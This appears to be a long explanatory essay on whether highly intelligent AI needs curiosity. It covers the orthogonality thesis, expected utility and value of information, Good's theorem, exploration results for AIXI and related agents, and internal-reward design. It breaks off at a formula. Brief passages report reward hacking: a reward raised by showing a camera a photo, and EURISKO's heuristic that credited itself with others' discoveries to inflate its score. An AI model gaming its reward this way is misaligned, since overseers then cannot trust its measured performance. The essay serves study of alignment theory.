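# Does superintelligence need curiosity? Heuristics, utility functions and the orthogonality thesis

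## The question and the terms it uses

The orthogonality thesis holds that a mind's intelligence and its ultimate goals can vary independently, so a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal, including a pointless or harmful one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It has since become a common premise in arguments that a superintelligence, a system far better than the best humans at nearly every task, could be dangerous. Some critics reject the thesis because they think no mind could become highly intelligent without something like the rules of thumb and drives, such as curiosity, that people rely on. If they are right, the builders of such a mind could not simply write down a goal and have the mind pursue only that goal.

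The standard example in this debate is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Suppose it encounters electromagnetism for the first time when it sees a compass needle swing near an electric current. The movement has no obvious bearing on paperclips. A curious physicist would investigate it anyway, but the machine might not. If it doesn't, it will never have electric motors, and a more curious competitor will soon outproduce it. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, discusses this case and answers that the machine would study electromagnetism, because it could see as well as we can that such research tends to lead to more paperclips later. The critics doubt that a real machine, with limited time and computing power, could rely on that kind of foresight alone.

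### Heuristics, goals and utility

A heuristic is a rule or tendency that takes little computation and usually gives good results where exact calculation would be impractical. Francis Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, uses chess to show why heuristics are needed. A player has about 30 possible moves at each turn and a game has about 60 turns, so there are 30<sup>60</sup>, or roughly 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, sequences to compare, more than the number of particles in the universe. A player who follows a rule like "keep the king behind its pawns" never looks at most of these sequences. However, the rule is sometimes wrong, and it doesn't help outside chess. A bounded agent is a system with limited computing power, memory, time or data, which includes every physical system.

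A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to reach another goal. The same activity can be either. One student learns physics for love of the subject and another for the salary, and their behaviour may look identical for a long time. Bostrom warns against calling instrumental goals "drives" because the word suggests an inner urge that willpower has to resist. He gives the example of filing a tax return, which nearly everyone does but nobody would call a human drive.

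Economists and AI researchers often write an agent's final goals as a utility function, *U*, which gives every outcome a number, higher for the outcomes the agent prefers. Actions seldom have certain results, so the agent multiplies each outcome's number by its probability, adds up the products, and picks the action with the highest total. That total is the action's expected utility:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

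Here *a* is an action, *o* runs over the possible outcomes, and *P(o | a)* is the probability of an outcome if the agent takes that action. Suppose the paperclip machine's utility is the number of paperclips it makes this year. With its old press it will make 1,000 for certain. If it builds an electric press instead, there is a 30% chance that the press works and it makes 5,000, and a 70% chance that the press fails and it makes only 200. The expected utility of building is 0.3 × 5,000 + 0.7 × 200 = 1,640, so the machine builds the electric press, although its utility function gives no value to learning about electricity. If the chance of success were 10%, the expected utility would be 680 and the machine would keep the old press. The choice depends on the probabilities, and the machine needs a way to estimate them even for a phenomenon that nobody has studied yet.

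An agent can explore, which means acting to gain information instead of taking the option that currently looks best. The value of information is how much the agent's expected utility rises if it learns something before it chooses.

Utility functions play two roles in discussions of AI, which Stuart Armstrong calls prescriptive and descriptive in *General Purpose Intelligence*. A prescriptive function is one that a programmer writes into the machine and the machine uses to make choices. A descriptive function is one that an observer uses to summarise preferences the machine has for other reasons. Armstrong points out that the orthogonality thesis is trivially true for a machine with a prescriptive function, because the programmer can swap one function for another without changing the planning machinery. But many designs, among which he counts neural networks and humans, have no separate utility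 function to swap.

This matters because today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which developers train instead of writing goals into them. One common training method, reinforcement learning, computes a number called a reward from what the system did and uses it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reward is easy to confuse with utility because both measure how well things went. But a utility function over states of the world scores the world itself, for instance by how many paperclips exist, while a reward scores a measurement, such as how many paperclips a camera counts. Holding a photograph of paperclips in front of the camera would raise the reward without changing the number of paperclips. Researchers call exploiting such loopholes reward hacking. AIXI-tl, a mathematical design for an extremely capable learner, provides a theoretical counterpart. According to Arbital,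 its goals can only be functions of its own sense data, such as a reward signal, and it would be hard to rework the design so that its goal was about the number of diamonds in the world.

A reward also does not automatically become the trained system's goal. The designer has a specified objective, the goal that the system is supposed to pursue. The reward stands in for that objective during training, but the goal the system ends up with may differ from both. Developers sometimes add a curiosity reward, a bonus for novelty, surprise or learning progress. A system trained on this bonus may or may not develop a curiosity drive, a built-in tendency to seek new or surprising information for its own sake.

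### Three senses of curiosity

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares complains in *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* that people confuse three things by using one word for all of them.

In one sense, curiosity is something people enjoy and care about for its own sake. For example, someone might spend a holiday reading about black holes without expecting any practical benefit. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI risk theorist, say that humans enjoy following their curiosity and, on reflection, approve of that enjoyment.

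Curiosity is also an evolved drive that leads animals to investigate things. Psychologists study it in creatures that have no opinions about the worth of knowledge. *Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2025) collects some of the findings. Babies would rather play with a toy car that seems to have passed through a solid wall than with an ordinary one, and monkeys look longer at images they have not seen before.

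Finally, curiosity can mean a set of useful behaviours: noticing that something is surprising or confusing, keeping attention on it until finding an explanation, and then using that explanation.

Soares agrees that an AI which achieves difficult things will probably need to behave curiously. The bad argument says that because an AI must be curious in order to learn, it will love knowledge as we do, and some people add that it will want to keep humans around because we are interesting. This shifts the meaning of "curious" from how the machine behaves to what it values for its own sake. Soares draws a comparison with survival. A robot sent to fetch coffee has to avoid being destroyed on the way, but it need not fear death. It may simply discard every plan that involves walking in front of a truck.

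To infer the drive from the behaviours, the argument must also assume that only a drive could produce them, or at least that a real learner would come upon no other way to produce them. A commenter on Soares's post offers a version of this premise, granting that a superintelligence may well be able to plan its way into curious behaviour, "but how do you get there?" This is a serious argument about learning, and pointing out that a word is ambiguous does not answer it. The argument needs a further premise to get from the drive to the enjoyed end. Yudkowsky and Soares treat a basic drive and the approval of that drive as separate pieces of machinery, and think that an AI with a curiosity drive might well replace it with something more efficient.

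People also make the slide in reverse, reasoning that a machine that takes no delight in discovery will never investigate anything. That was the worry about electromagnetism, and it assumes that only delight can start an investigation.

### Three forms of the orthogonality thesis

Bostrom writes that "intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely ..." meaning that more or less any level of intelligence could "in principle" go together with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, not wisdom. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of an imaginary man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. Such a man might be irrational but could still plan brilliantly.

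Bostrom qualifies the thesis in several ways. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a very complicated goal. A system may need some processing power before a goal can affect its decisions. A mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong goes further and calls the thesis false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and goals so unwieldy that they cripple the agent, such as one that takes twenty years to look up each time.

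With those exceptions granted, writers still use the name for claims of very different strength.

The weak form of the orthogonality thesis claims that, for almost any goal, a highly intelligent agent that pursues it could exist. It does not require that anyone be able to build the agent, which may need an impractical amount of computing power.

The strong form adds that pursuing a goal intelligently is no harder than finding out how to achieve it. Arbital explains this by imagining that aliens offer humanity a fortune for every paperclip. We could work out how to make a great many without special trouble, and we would not forget to grow food. According to the strong form, an agent that simply wants paperclips can be at least as good at making them as we would be for pay, and it does not need a twisted or defective mind to keep wanting them. In the discussion below the entry, Yudkowsky and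 Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, differ on how exact this equality has to be. Yudkowsky proposes that a paperclip maximizer with 95% of the cognitive efficiency of any other agent would be enough. Christiano had assumed a stricter standard, on which the gap shrinks towards zero as systems become more sophisticated. He thought near-certainty about the thesis was unreasonable on either standard.

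The practical form of the thesis is that the engineering methods people will actually use could produce a highly intelligent agent with almost any goal. In a 2012 footnote, Bostrom limits his own thesis to logical possibility and says that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal might be hard even for people who knew how to build the intelligence. Armstrong expects the first AIs to come from particular teams whose methods aim at a narrow range of goals. For designers, he thinks, the thesis is mainly a warning that intelligence alone does not guarantee good goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) restates the thesis just as cautiously, as the claim that skill at means-ends reasoning does not guarantee any particular final goal. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, accepts that a superintelligence devoted to paperclips could exist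 but rejects the "practically-relevant version" of the thesis. He thinks that separating great intelligence from sensible goals would normally take some effort.

People confuse different forms of the thesis without noticing. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes part of the confusion to the name, because statisticians use "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". Read that way, the thesis makes a different and much stronger claim, that an agent's intelligence is no evidence of its likely goals. In an informal poll for the post, 14 of 16 people took the thesis to mean that intelligence and goals have little or no relationship. When the question was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose options about theoretical possibility. The samples are tiny and the first question was ambiguous, but people clearly hold both readings.

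### The argument in four steps

The case against the thesis from heuristics and curiosity comes in many versions, most of them informal. Its core is this:

1. Intelligence on limited hardware needs heuristics.
2. Some of these heuristics, curiosity among them, work only as ends in themselves.
3. No designer can subordinate such ends to an arbitrary objective.
4. So no designer can give a highly intelligent agent an arbitrary utility function.

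The argument targets the practical form of the orthogonality thesis. It does not affect the weak form, because an agent with unlimited computing power would not need heuristics, and researchers can already write down formulas for unlimited agents that will pursue whatever goal they are given. It casts some doubt on the strong form, since an agent that had to restrain its own curiosity would be doing extra work that the paperclip problem itself does not require.

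Hardly anyone in the debate denies that bounded agents need heuristics. Yudkowsky and Soares reject step 2. In their view, curiosity does a job that estimates of the value of information can do as well. They accept that language models may mix some useful strategies into their final values, as humans did, but they deny that an intelligent mind has to work this way. Another commenter under Soares's post also rejects step 2, and argues from machine learning that training produces curiosity if curiosity raises the reward and not otherwise.

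Someone who thinks limited learners need built-in curiosity can accept step 2 and still reject step 3, because a designer might keep the drive weak relative to the main objective, or switch it off once the system is clever enough to plan its own research. Elon Musk has proposed that his company xAI build a maximally curious AI, which would avoid the conflict in step 3 by making curiosity the objective. Scott Alexander replies in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that this plan would not work and would be bad if it did.

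Heylighen comes closest to defending the whole chain, though his argument concerns values in general and gives curiosity no special place. He argues that a mind needs many built-in values to tell it what is relevant, and that a mind with a single utility function would be overwhelmed by possibilities like those the chess player faces. Aaronson and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel reach similar conclusions for different reasons. Aaronson argues that learning tends to improve people's goals as well as their abilities, and Goertzel doubts that every pairing of intelligence and goal is plausible in practice, whatever may be possible in principle.

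Armstrong concedes that many designs have no separate utility function, but he still defends a version of the orthogonality thesis for them. His informal test for a goal depends only on results. If an agent starts from very different situations and still ends up making ice cream, then ice cream is among its goals, however it works internally. By that test, step 4 could be true as stated, and training could still produce a highly intelligent system with a bizarre goal.

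## The view that curiosity can be calculated from any goal

Yudkowsky and Soares think that an agent can get everything curiosity does for humans by estimating how useful new information would be for whatever it already wants. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they accept that a mind that never investigated anything would do badly, and might even die because of something it hadn't learned. They think this is probably why animals evolved curiosity. But a mind that doesn't enjoy discovery could still investigate because the information would help it achieve its goals.

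The difficult cases are those where nobody can say beforehand what the benefit of investigating would be. Suppose you notice an odd-looking patch of soil, dig it up for no particular reason, and find buried treasure. A calculating machine would apparently have walked past. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that anyone who can make up this story already knows that investigating certain kinds of oddity is sometimes useful. Human instincts reflect the same knowledge. People are very curious about a strange squawking in the bathroom, slightly curious about a discoloured patch of ground, and not at all curious about why their hand is still attached to their wrist. A different kind of mind could review the cases where curiosity helped and form a general concept of information that turns out to be useful for non-obvious reasons. It could then adopt a policy of always checking the squawking, and checking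 the soil when that takes little effort, and adjust the policy as results came in.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect calculating when to investigate to work better than human curiosity, which is far older than science. For a long time people thought an angry Thor was a great explanation for lightning, and students today are often bored by the mathematical explanation, which is much more useful. Yudkowsky and Soares call this kind of calculation the most likely method for a superintelligence, but they don't predict that every AI will use it. They are more confident that an AI won't care about the human style of curiosity for its own sake.

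### Putting a number on a study

The value of information has an exact definition. Suppose an agent can either choose an action now or first carry out a study with several possible results. For each result, it works out which action would then be best and how much utility to expect from it. It averages these figures, weighting each by the probability of the result, and subtracts the expected utility of the best action it could take without the study:

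$$VOI = \sum_{k} P(e_k)\,\max_{a} EU(a \mid e_k) \;-\; \max_{a} EU(a)$$

Here *e<sub>k</sub>* is a possible result, *P(e<sub>k</sub>)* is its probability, and *EU(a | e<sub>k</sub>)* is the expected utility of action *a* once the agent knows that result.

Suppose a paperclip machine has a known method that yields 100 paperclips and an untested method that yields 600 with probability 0.1 and otherwise none. The untested method has an expected yield of only 60, so a machine that has to choose now will use the known one. If a study can first reveal for certain whether the new method works, the machine will make 600 paperclips one time in ten and use the old method to make 100 the other nine times. The expected yield with the study is 0.1 × 600 + 0.9 × 100 = 150, so the study is worth up to 50 paperclips. If the study is right only 90% of the time, a favourable result raises the probability that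 the new method works to one half, which still makes it the better bet, and the study is worth up to 36.

If the probability that the new method works falls to 0.01, the expectation with perfect information is 0.01 × 600 + 0.99 × 100 = 105, so the study is worth only 5. If the study uses resources worth 20, a machine whose only goal is making paperclips will not run it. A machine that also gets a curiosity reward of 30 for investigating will run it, because 5 + 30 is more than 20.

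| Chance that the new method works | Value of the study | Cost of the study | Machine that wants only paperclips | Machine with a curiosity reward of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 20 | Studies, expects 130 paperclips | Studies, expects 130 paperclips |
| 0.01 | 5 | 20 | Declines, expects 100 paperclips | Studies, expects 85 paperclips |

The curiosity reward makes no difference in the first row, but in the second it reduces the machine's output by an average of 15 paperclips. Yudkowsky and Soares have this waste in mind when they say that calculation avoids distractions such as useless puzzle games. However, the comparison assumes that the machine has the probability right. If it assigns a probability of 0.01 when the evidence would support 0.1, the curious machine makes more paperclips, 130 to 100.

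The steps of the calculation would be the same if the goal were curing patients or writing poems instead of making paperclips, because the goal enters the formula only through the utility of each outcome. The goal does affect which studies are worth doing. A catalogue of rhymes could help a machine write poems, but it is of little use for making paperclips. With any of these goals, a machine can look for the knowledge it can use without wanting knowledge for its own sake.

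### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an ideal agent never lowers its expected utility by getting free information before it chooses. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the result back further, to a paper Hosiasson published in 1931. Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in the 1920s, in a note published posthumously as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990).

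To prove this, let *b* be the action the agent would choose without the study. After any result, the agent can still choose *b*, so the best action available is at least as good as *b* in light of that result. The same is therefore true on average, and the average of *b*'s expected utility over all the results is the expected utility *b* had before the study. So the value of information can't be negative. It is greater than zero if there is some chance that the study will show another action to be better than *b*.

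The guarantee holds only in expectation, so learning something true can still lead to a worse outcome in a particular case. *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew, 2024) gives an example. You think that sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying indoors is worth 8 units to you, and going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. You would stay in, because going out has an expected value of 7. Then you learn that it is either sunny or windy. Going out now has an expected value of 10, so you go, but it is windy and you get 6 when you could have had 8. Good's theorem holds because, before you learn anything, the expected loss from being misled like this never outweighs the expected gain from being helped.

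The theorem also depends on several assumptions. The information must be free, and getting it must change nothing else. Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* gives the example of an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check. The agent must also update its probabilities correctly, choose the best action afterwards, and be certain beforehand that it will do both. A prisoner lacks that certainty if he expects his captor to put a worm in his brain that makes him believe the opposite of whatever he sees, so he has no reason to look.

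*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a post on a philosophy blog, adds cases that the usual statement of the proof leaves out. In one, you would rather read a crime novel than a biography because you like the suspense. If you look up who the villain is, you will enjoy the novel less than the biography, so the free information makes you worse off. In another, a psychologist has worked out which of two boxes you would pick if you had no evidence, and has put a dollar in that one. You can read a note about where the dollar is, but it is only 90% reliable. You can expect the whole dollar if you ignore the note, but only 90 cents if you read it, because you will then follow it.

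The crime novel example shows a limit to the claim that the goal makes no difference. An agent that cares about its own state of knowledge, or about being surprised, can have good reason to avoid free information. A goal about paperclips involves neither concern. The box example is about an agent whose choices others can predict. This could matter to an AI among other capable minds, but it has nothing to do with whether the agent is curious.

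Yudkowsky and Soares can use the theorem to prove that an ideal agent already has a reason to learn, whatever it wants to do with the knowledge. But every real study uses some resources, and the theorem doesn't show whether a particular study is worth the resources an ordinary agent would spend on it.

### Exploring without boredom

Arbital's argument about electromagnetism applies the same idea to basic science. A critic who says that a paperclip maximizer would ignore electromagnetism and lose to more curious rivals has to know that studying it is the better policy for making paperclips. This is a fact about the world, so a sufficiently capable machine would know it too.

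The critic has the benefit of hindsight, since someone who saw a compass needle swing for the first time could not have predicted the electric motor. But the machine only needs some reason to think that unexplained forces are worth investigating, and the history of science supplies plenty. The argument works less well for a machine that has to begin without this history.

A related objection is that an agent which wants something for its own sake will always be better at getting it than one which wants it only as a means, so competition will leave only the first kind. Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goks* replies that thinking constantly involves doing one task for the sake of another, and that this doesn't interfere with the later task. Fetching milk from the refrigerator in order to drink it is hardly more difficult than fetching it for its own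 sake. A competent agent needs this skill for everything it does, including research.

People who accept this about curiosity sometimes think that boredom is different, and that a machine that never got bored would keep doing the same thing. Any agent that learns from experience faces the exploration-exploitation tradeoff, because time spent exploring is time not spent on the option that now looks best. The standard example is a row of levers that pay different amounts, with too little time to pull them all. A good strategy is to try some of them, learn how much the payoffs vary, and then keep pulling the best one found.

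How much an agent should explore depends on how long it can use what it finds. Suppose the paperclip machine can't buy a study and can only learn about the new method by using it for a year. The old method yields 100 paperclips a year, and there is a 1% chance that the new one yields 600. The trial year loses 94 paperclips on average, because the machine gives up 100 for an expected 6. But the 1% chance of making 500 more in every later year adds an average of 5 a year. The machine should therefore try the new method if it has at least 19 years left after the trial, and otherwise keep using the old one. A machine that follows this rule will try new methods early in its life and keep to familiar ones near the end, without boredom playing any part.

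Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) describes the same pattern on a larger scale. A paperclip maximizer would at first devote many resources to finding better ways to gather resources and make paperclips. As the improvements shrank, it would shift those resources to production and repeatedly use the best method it had found. Yudkowsky thinks humans are different because evolution turned exploration from a useful policy into something we value for itself, so that a steady supply of moderately new experiences is part of what makes a life go well for us. He warns against inferring that every rational agent must sometimes get bored because it faces the tradeoff between exploring and using what it already knows. Boredom is one way to handle that tradeoff, and he doubts that it is the most efficient.

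In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants to eat tasty cheesecake and has a billion galaxies to make it from. It can't calculate the best recipe, so it spends a million years and uses up one galaxy trying every plausible kind, never the same one twice. When further trials no longer promise a noticeable improvement, it turns all the remaining galaxies into the best cheesecake it has found and eats that until the end of time. A human would find this unbearable, but the superintelligence explored very thoroughly and would have tried any technology that might help.

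Such a mind would also have no reason to give itself curiosity later. People open car doors because they want to drive somewhere. Nobody wishes for a drug that would make opening car doors delightful, and someone who took it might keep opening and closing the door instead of driving anywhere. Yudkowsky and Soares think a pill for curiosity would look much the same to a machine that already investigated whatever was worth investigating. The machine might correctly predict that it would enjoy its new curiosity and never want to go back. But it would also predict that satisfying that curiosity would use some of its resources, leaving it with less of what it wants now.

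This last argument depends on the machine's existing estimates being good. A machine that knew it tended to undervalue strange information might sensibly give itself an extra reward for investigating, as people set their clocks five minutes fast. This curiosity reward would be a means to its other goals.

### A population with no curious member

Humans are curious creatures that have to learn almost everything within one lifetime. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on machine learning, argues in a comment under *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* that software doesn't have this limitation. A kitten has to play because nobody can copy an adult cat's brain into its skull. A robot cat could start with the trained network of every robot cat before it, and would need only seconds or minutes to adjust to its own body.

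Gwern expects curiosity to emerge only under particular conditions. The environment has to be unpredictable, but not so unpredictable that learning is useless. The creature has to be able to act on what it learns, remember it, and live long enough for the benefits to outweigh the effort of learning. Plants are never curious, and the young are more curious than the old. Neural networks that pool their experience can escape several of these conditions. They can learn from videos of humans trying all sorts of things, including foolish ones. They can also practise in simulations, or explore by taking a random action now and then, which Gwern calls about the dumbest possible method but says works surprisingly well.

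Trying a new method is also worth more when machines share their results. Suppose 1,000 paperclip machines all use a method that yields 100 a year, and a new method has a 1% chance of yielding 600. If one machine tries it for a year, it makes 94 fewer paperclips on average. A machine working alone for only a couple of years couldn't expect to recover that loss. But in the group, the other 999 learn the result, and each has a 1% chance of gaining 500 in the following year alone, for a total expected gain of 4,995.

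Gwern suggests that the individual machines could be the opposite of curious. In posterior sampling, a system picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by how probable each one currently seems, and acts as if it were true. If a population of machines does this and their shared evidence gives a 10% chance that the new method works, about a tenth of them will use it with complete conviction and the rest will ignore it. Each machine follows its theory until the theory succeeds or fails. The shared network learns from all of them, so the population explores even though no individual machine is trying to find anything out.

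This is a good argument against the idea that exploration requires a curious individual. It is less decisive against the idea that exploration requires some built-in tendency to explore, since the designer has to supply the random actions or the sampling rule unless training produces a substitute. Random actions also have limits. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) point out in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an agent that makes them rarer over time can miss features of the world that appear only at increasingly long intervals. How far today's systems can do without a curiosity reward is an empirical question.

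### Trouble for ideal agents

The value of information is easy to compute for two methods and one study, but an agent in the real world can't compute it exactly. Each study can lead to further studies, so the possibilities multiply as they do in chess. The agent also has to assign probabilities to results that no one has imagined yet.

This difficulty applies to every goal, and calculating how to cure diseases would be just as hopeless. Arbital's entry on orthogonality similarly notes that the known formulas for unlimited agents take enormous computing power whatever the goal, and that there is no known reason why a practical version should exist for an agent that wants happiness but not for one that wants paperclips. The critic needs a further argument to show that the shortcuts that make intelligence practical also restrict its goals.

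One might expect an agent with unlimited computing power, at least, to explore well. The standard model of such an agent is AIXI, which Hutter devised in 2000. Before it observes anything, AIXI assigns a probability to every environment that a computer program could generate. These probabilities are called its prior, and they are usually higher for environments with shorter programs. AIXI updates them with each observation and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward, giving less weight to later rewards. No computer can run AIXI, but AIXI-tl, mentioned earlier, is a version with limits on computing time and program length.

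Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that AIXI can fail to explore at all if it starts with an unlucky prior. They pick any fixed routine that a computer could carry out and describe a world that behaves normally while the agent follows the routine, but gives zero reward for ever once the agent departs from it. They then build a prior that gives this world a very high probability. As long as AIXI follows the routine, everything it sees fits this world and the normal world equally well, so its belief in the penalty never weakens. It could discover that there is no penalty only by departing from the routine, which it expects would end its reward for ever.

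AIXI abandons the routine only if the routine's expected reward is close to zero. On a scale where the highest possible reward is 1, Leike and Hutter can set the threshold at 0.01 by having AIXI assign the threat a probability of about 99%. In one of their examples, the agent earns a point for each binary digit it predicts correctly. A routine that gets only every third digit right does worse than tossing a coin, but AIXI will still follow it.

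This doesn't contradict Good's theorem. AIXI would take free information, but it expects exploration to lose it a great deal of reward, which is a reasonable belief given its prior. An agent calculates the value of information from its own probabilities, so if it has badly misjudged the world, it will also misjudge what is worth finding out and may never collect the evidence that would correct it. Leike and Hutter consider priors like this one unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory way to say which priors are natural. Leike and Hutter trace the underlying problem to discounting. An agent that gives less weight to later rewards has to start exploiting as soon as possible, so it relies on its prior early on and then keeps the prior's biases.

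They suggest adding an exploration component, which seems to support built-in curiosity. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes Inq, an agent with such a component.

The more Inq expects to learn from an expedition, the more likely it is to start one, so it "gets distracted from reward maximization by its inquisitiveness", as *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* puts it. But this exploration makes Inq strongly asymptotically optimal, which AIXI is not. This means that in any computable environment, Inq will eventually do as well as any agent could from the position it has reached.

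Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent with this guarantee will, with probability 1, end up either destroyed or so incapacitated that it no longer has the means to destroy itself. However often an action has failed, there is a computable world exactly like this one except that the next attempt brings perfect rewards for ever. An agent that must eventually do well in every computable world can't ignore that possibility, so it has to keep trying everything, including things that may destroy it. If each attempt at one of them carries a 1% risk of destruction, the chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is about 4 in 100,000, and the agent never stops trying. The proof assumes that no course of action in the real environment leads to near-perfect rewards for ever, though the result holds for Inq and the other known agents of this type even without that assumption.

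One of the three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, though asymptotic optimality would have required him to, and it bothered him that he might be missing out.

An agent that weighs the value of information can stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an agent two buttons. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second has an even chance of never giving any reward, and otherwise starts giving a reward of 1 at some unknown time. At first, one try of the second button raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875, so it should explore. But if it tries the button at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that the button will ever give a reward has fallen to about 1 in 103. Another try then has an expected value of less than 0.46, so the agent gives up. It might be wrong about the button, but Cohen and colleagues consider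 giving up reasonable in a dangerous world.

Neither result shows that a curiosity drive works better than calculation. AIXI can explore too little because of a bad prior, while Inq, which is much closer to being curious, explores until something kills it. Gwern's population of fanatics can survive losing some members, but not an experiment that destroys them all. Any learner that can make irreversible mistakes needs some prior knowledge of what is safe and worth trying. Cohen and colleagues' solution is an agent called Mentee, which gets that knowledge from a mentor. It is more likely to let the mentor choose the action when it expects to learn a lot. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less.

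### Whether rough estimates are enough

Yudkowsky and Soares don't think a real mind would work through the textbook formula. In a footnote to the supplement, they say that a mind that understood the value of information in general could use broader generalisations about how likely information is to be useful later. Suppose a machine has investigated 1,000 small anomalies and only five were useful, each leading to an improvement worth 10,000 paperclips. That is an average of 50 paperclips per anomaly. The machine can now investigate similar anomalies whenever doing so uses resources that would make fewer than 50 paperclips, even if it has no idea what it will find. It can refine the estimate by keeping separate records for different kinds of anomaly, such as strange noises and strange soil.

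A rule like this is a heuristic, but the machine doesn't value it for its own sake. If investigating anomalies stopped being useful, the machine that keeps records would lower its estimate of their value and investigate fewer of them, while a machine with a fixed curiosity reward would keep investigating them.

Estimating also takes time and computing power, and an agent can't always stop to estimate whether an estimate is worth making, so at some point it has to act on habit. Paul Christiano raises a more general version of this worry in the discussion below Arbital's entry. He thinks a powerful system might contain many internal processes that tend to grow for their own benefit, and that it might take constant effort to keep them all working for one overall goal. He doesn't expect a small loss of efficiency to matter much. In his rough model of two competing projects, whose productivity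 typically varies by a factor of two, a project with a 5% handicap still has about a 48% chance of winning. He worries more that people will guess an approach is 10% as effective as another when it is really 0.0001% as effective.

Rough estimates look good enough for a mature superintelligence with a long record of past discoveries, and they don't favour one goal over another. A beginner is in a harder position because it has no such record. The machine in the example could estimate what an anomaly was worth because it had already investigated a thousand of them. Some critics think only a built-in drive could have got it to investigate the first.

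## The view that limited learners need curiosity built in

A newborn animal has no past investigations to learn from, and neither does a machine that starts with random settings and learns by trial and error. If such a learner acts only on its own estimates, it may settle for the first thing that works. People who think curiosity has to be built in conclude that something other than the learner's own judgement must make it explore at the start.

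### Programs that looked for interesting ideas

The broader claim that intelligence depends on heuristics is almost as old as AI research. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the field, argued in the 1970s that solving a problem takes a test for solutions and a way to generate candidates. Chess has a simple test, checkmate, but nobody knows how to generate only winning moves. A player with limited time therefore has to search, and intelligence is largely the ability to choose well what to try next. Chess programs of the time sometimes searched a million branches, while the best human players seldom looked at more than a hundred.

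Newell and Simon also gave a simpler example. Someone could solve 5*x* + 2 = 3*x* + 10 by testing one number after another, but subtracting 3*x* and 2 from both sides and then dividing by 2 gives *x* = 4 without guessing. This method works because it contains information about algebra. People don't have to enjoy algebra to use it, and it works equally well whatever the answer will be used for. So the argument supports the claim that limited minds need heuristics, but it doesn't show that any heuristic has to be an end in itself.

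Curiosity becomes more relevant when there is no test for a solution. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat faced this problem with AM, a program from the 1970s that searched for new mathematical concepts. Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* describes heuristics that guided AM towards promising topics and experiments, and others that rated its discoveries for usefulness and "interestingness". AM added the discoveries to its stock of concepts and could build on them.

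AM eventually stalled because it couldn't find new heuristics for the new fields it had opened up. *EURISKO* (1983) describes Lenat's successor to AM, a program of the same name that was meant to discover heuristics as well as concepts. This was much harder than he had expected. AM had made small changes to pieces of code in the programming language LISP, each of which defined a mathematical concept. LISP is so closely related to mathematics that the altered code often defined another useful concept. When EURISKO altered heuristics in the same way, it nearly always produced useless rules, and Lenat had to design a new language in which small changes were more likely to make sense. The program needed a good way to generate ideas as well as a taste for interesting ones.

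EURISKO scored the worth of each of its concepts, up to 1,000. The journalist George Johnson describes how it used these scores to design fleets for a war game called Traveller. The score for energy guns fell from 500 to 100 after the program discovered how easily armour could stop them. EURISKO also recorded who or what had created each concept. At first the creator was always Lenat, but increasingly it was one of the program's heuristics.

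One heuristic raised its own score almost to the maximum by adding its name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic made a valuable discovery. This is an early example of reward hacking, and it shows that a built-in measure of what is worth pursuing can differ from what the designer cares about. But in the design of the Traveller fleets, such measures served a goal that the designer chose, since weapons gained or lost worth according to how they did in battle.

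### The optimal reward problem

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, put the case for built-in drives into mathematical form. Designers normally reward a learning system for doing what they want it to do. Sorg, Singh and Lewis asked whether rewarding something else might get better results. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, gives the example of a chess program. The designer wants it to win, but a reward for winning comes only once a game, so the program has little to learn from. An extra reward for taking the opponent's queen would give it more frequent guidance, even though the designer doesn't care about queens as such.

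To find the best reward, the designer first needs an objective that gives a score to everything the agent does and experiences over its lifetime. The designer also needs an agent with particular limits, and a collection of candidate rewards that it could learn from. The designer then gives the agent one of the candidates and lets it live out a lifetime trying to get as much of that reward as it can. At the end, the designer scores this lifetime by the original objective and ignores how much internal reward the agent collected. After repeating this for every candidate, the designer keeps the one that led to the highest average score:

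$$R^{*} = \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\,U_O(h) \mid h \sim M\langle G(R)\rangle\,\right]$$

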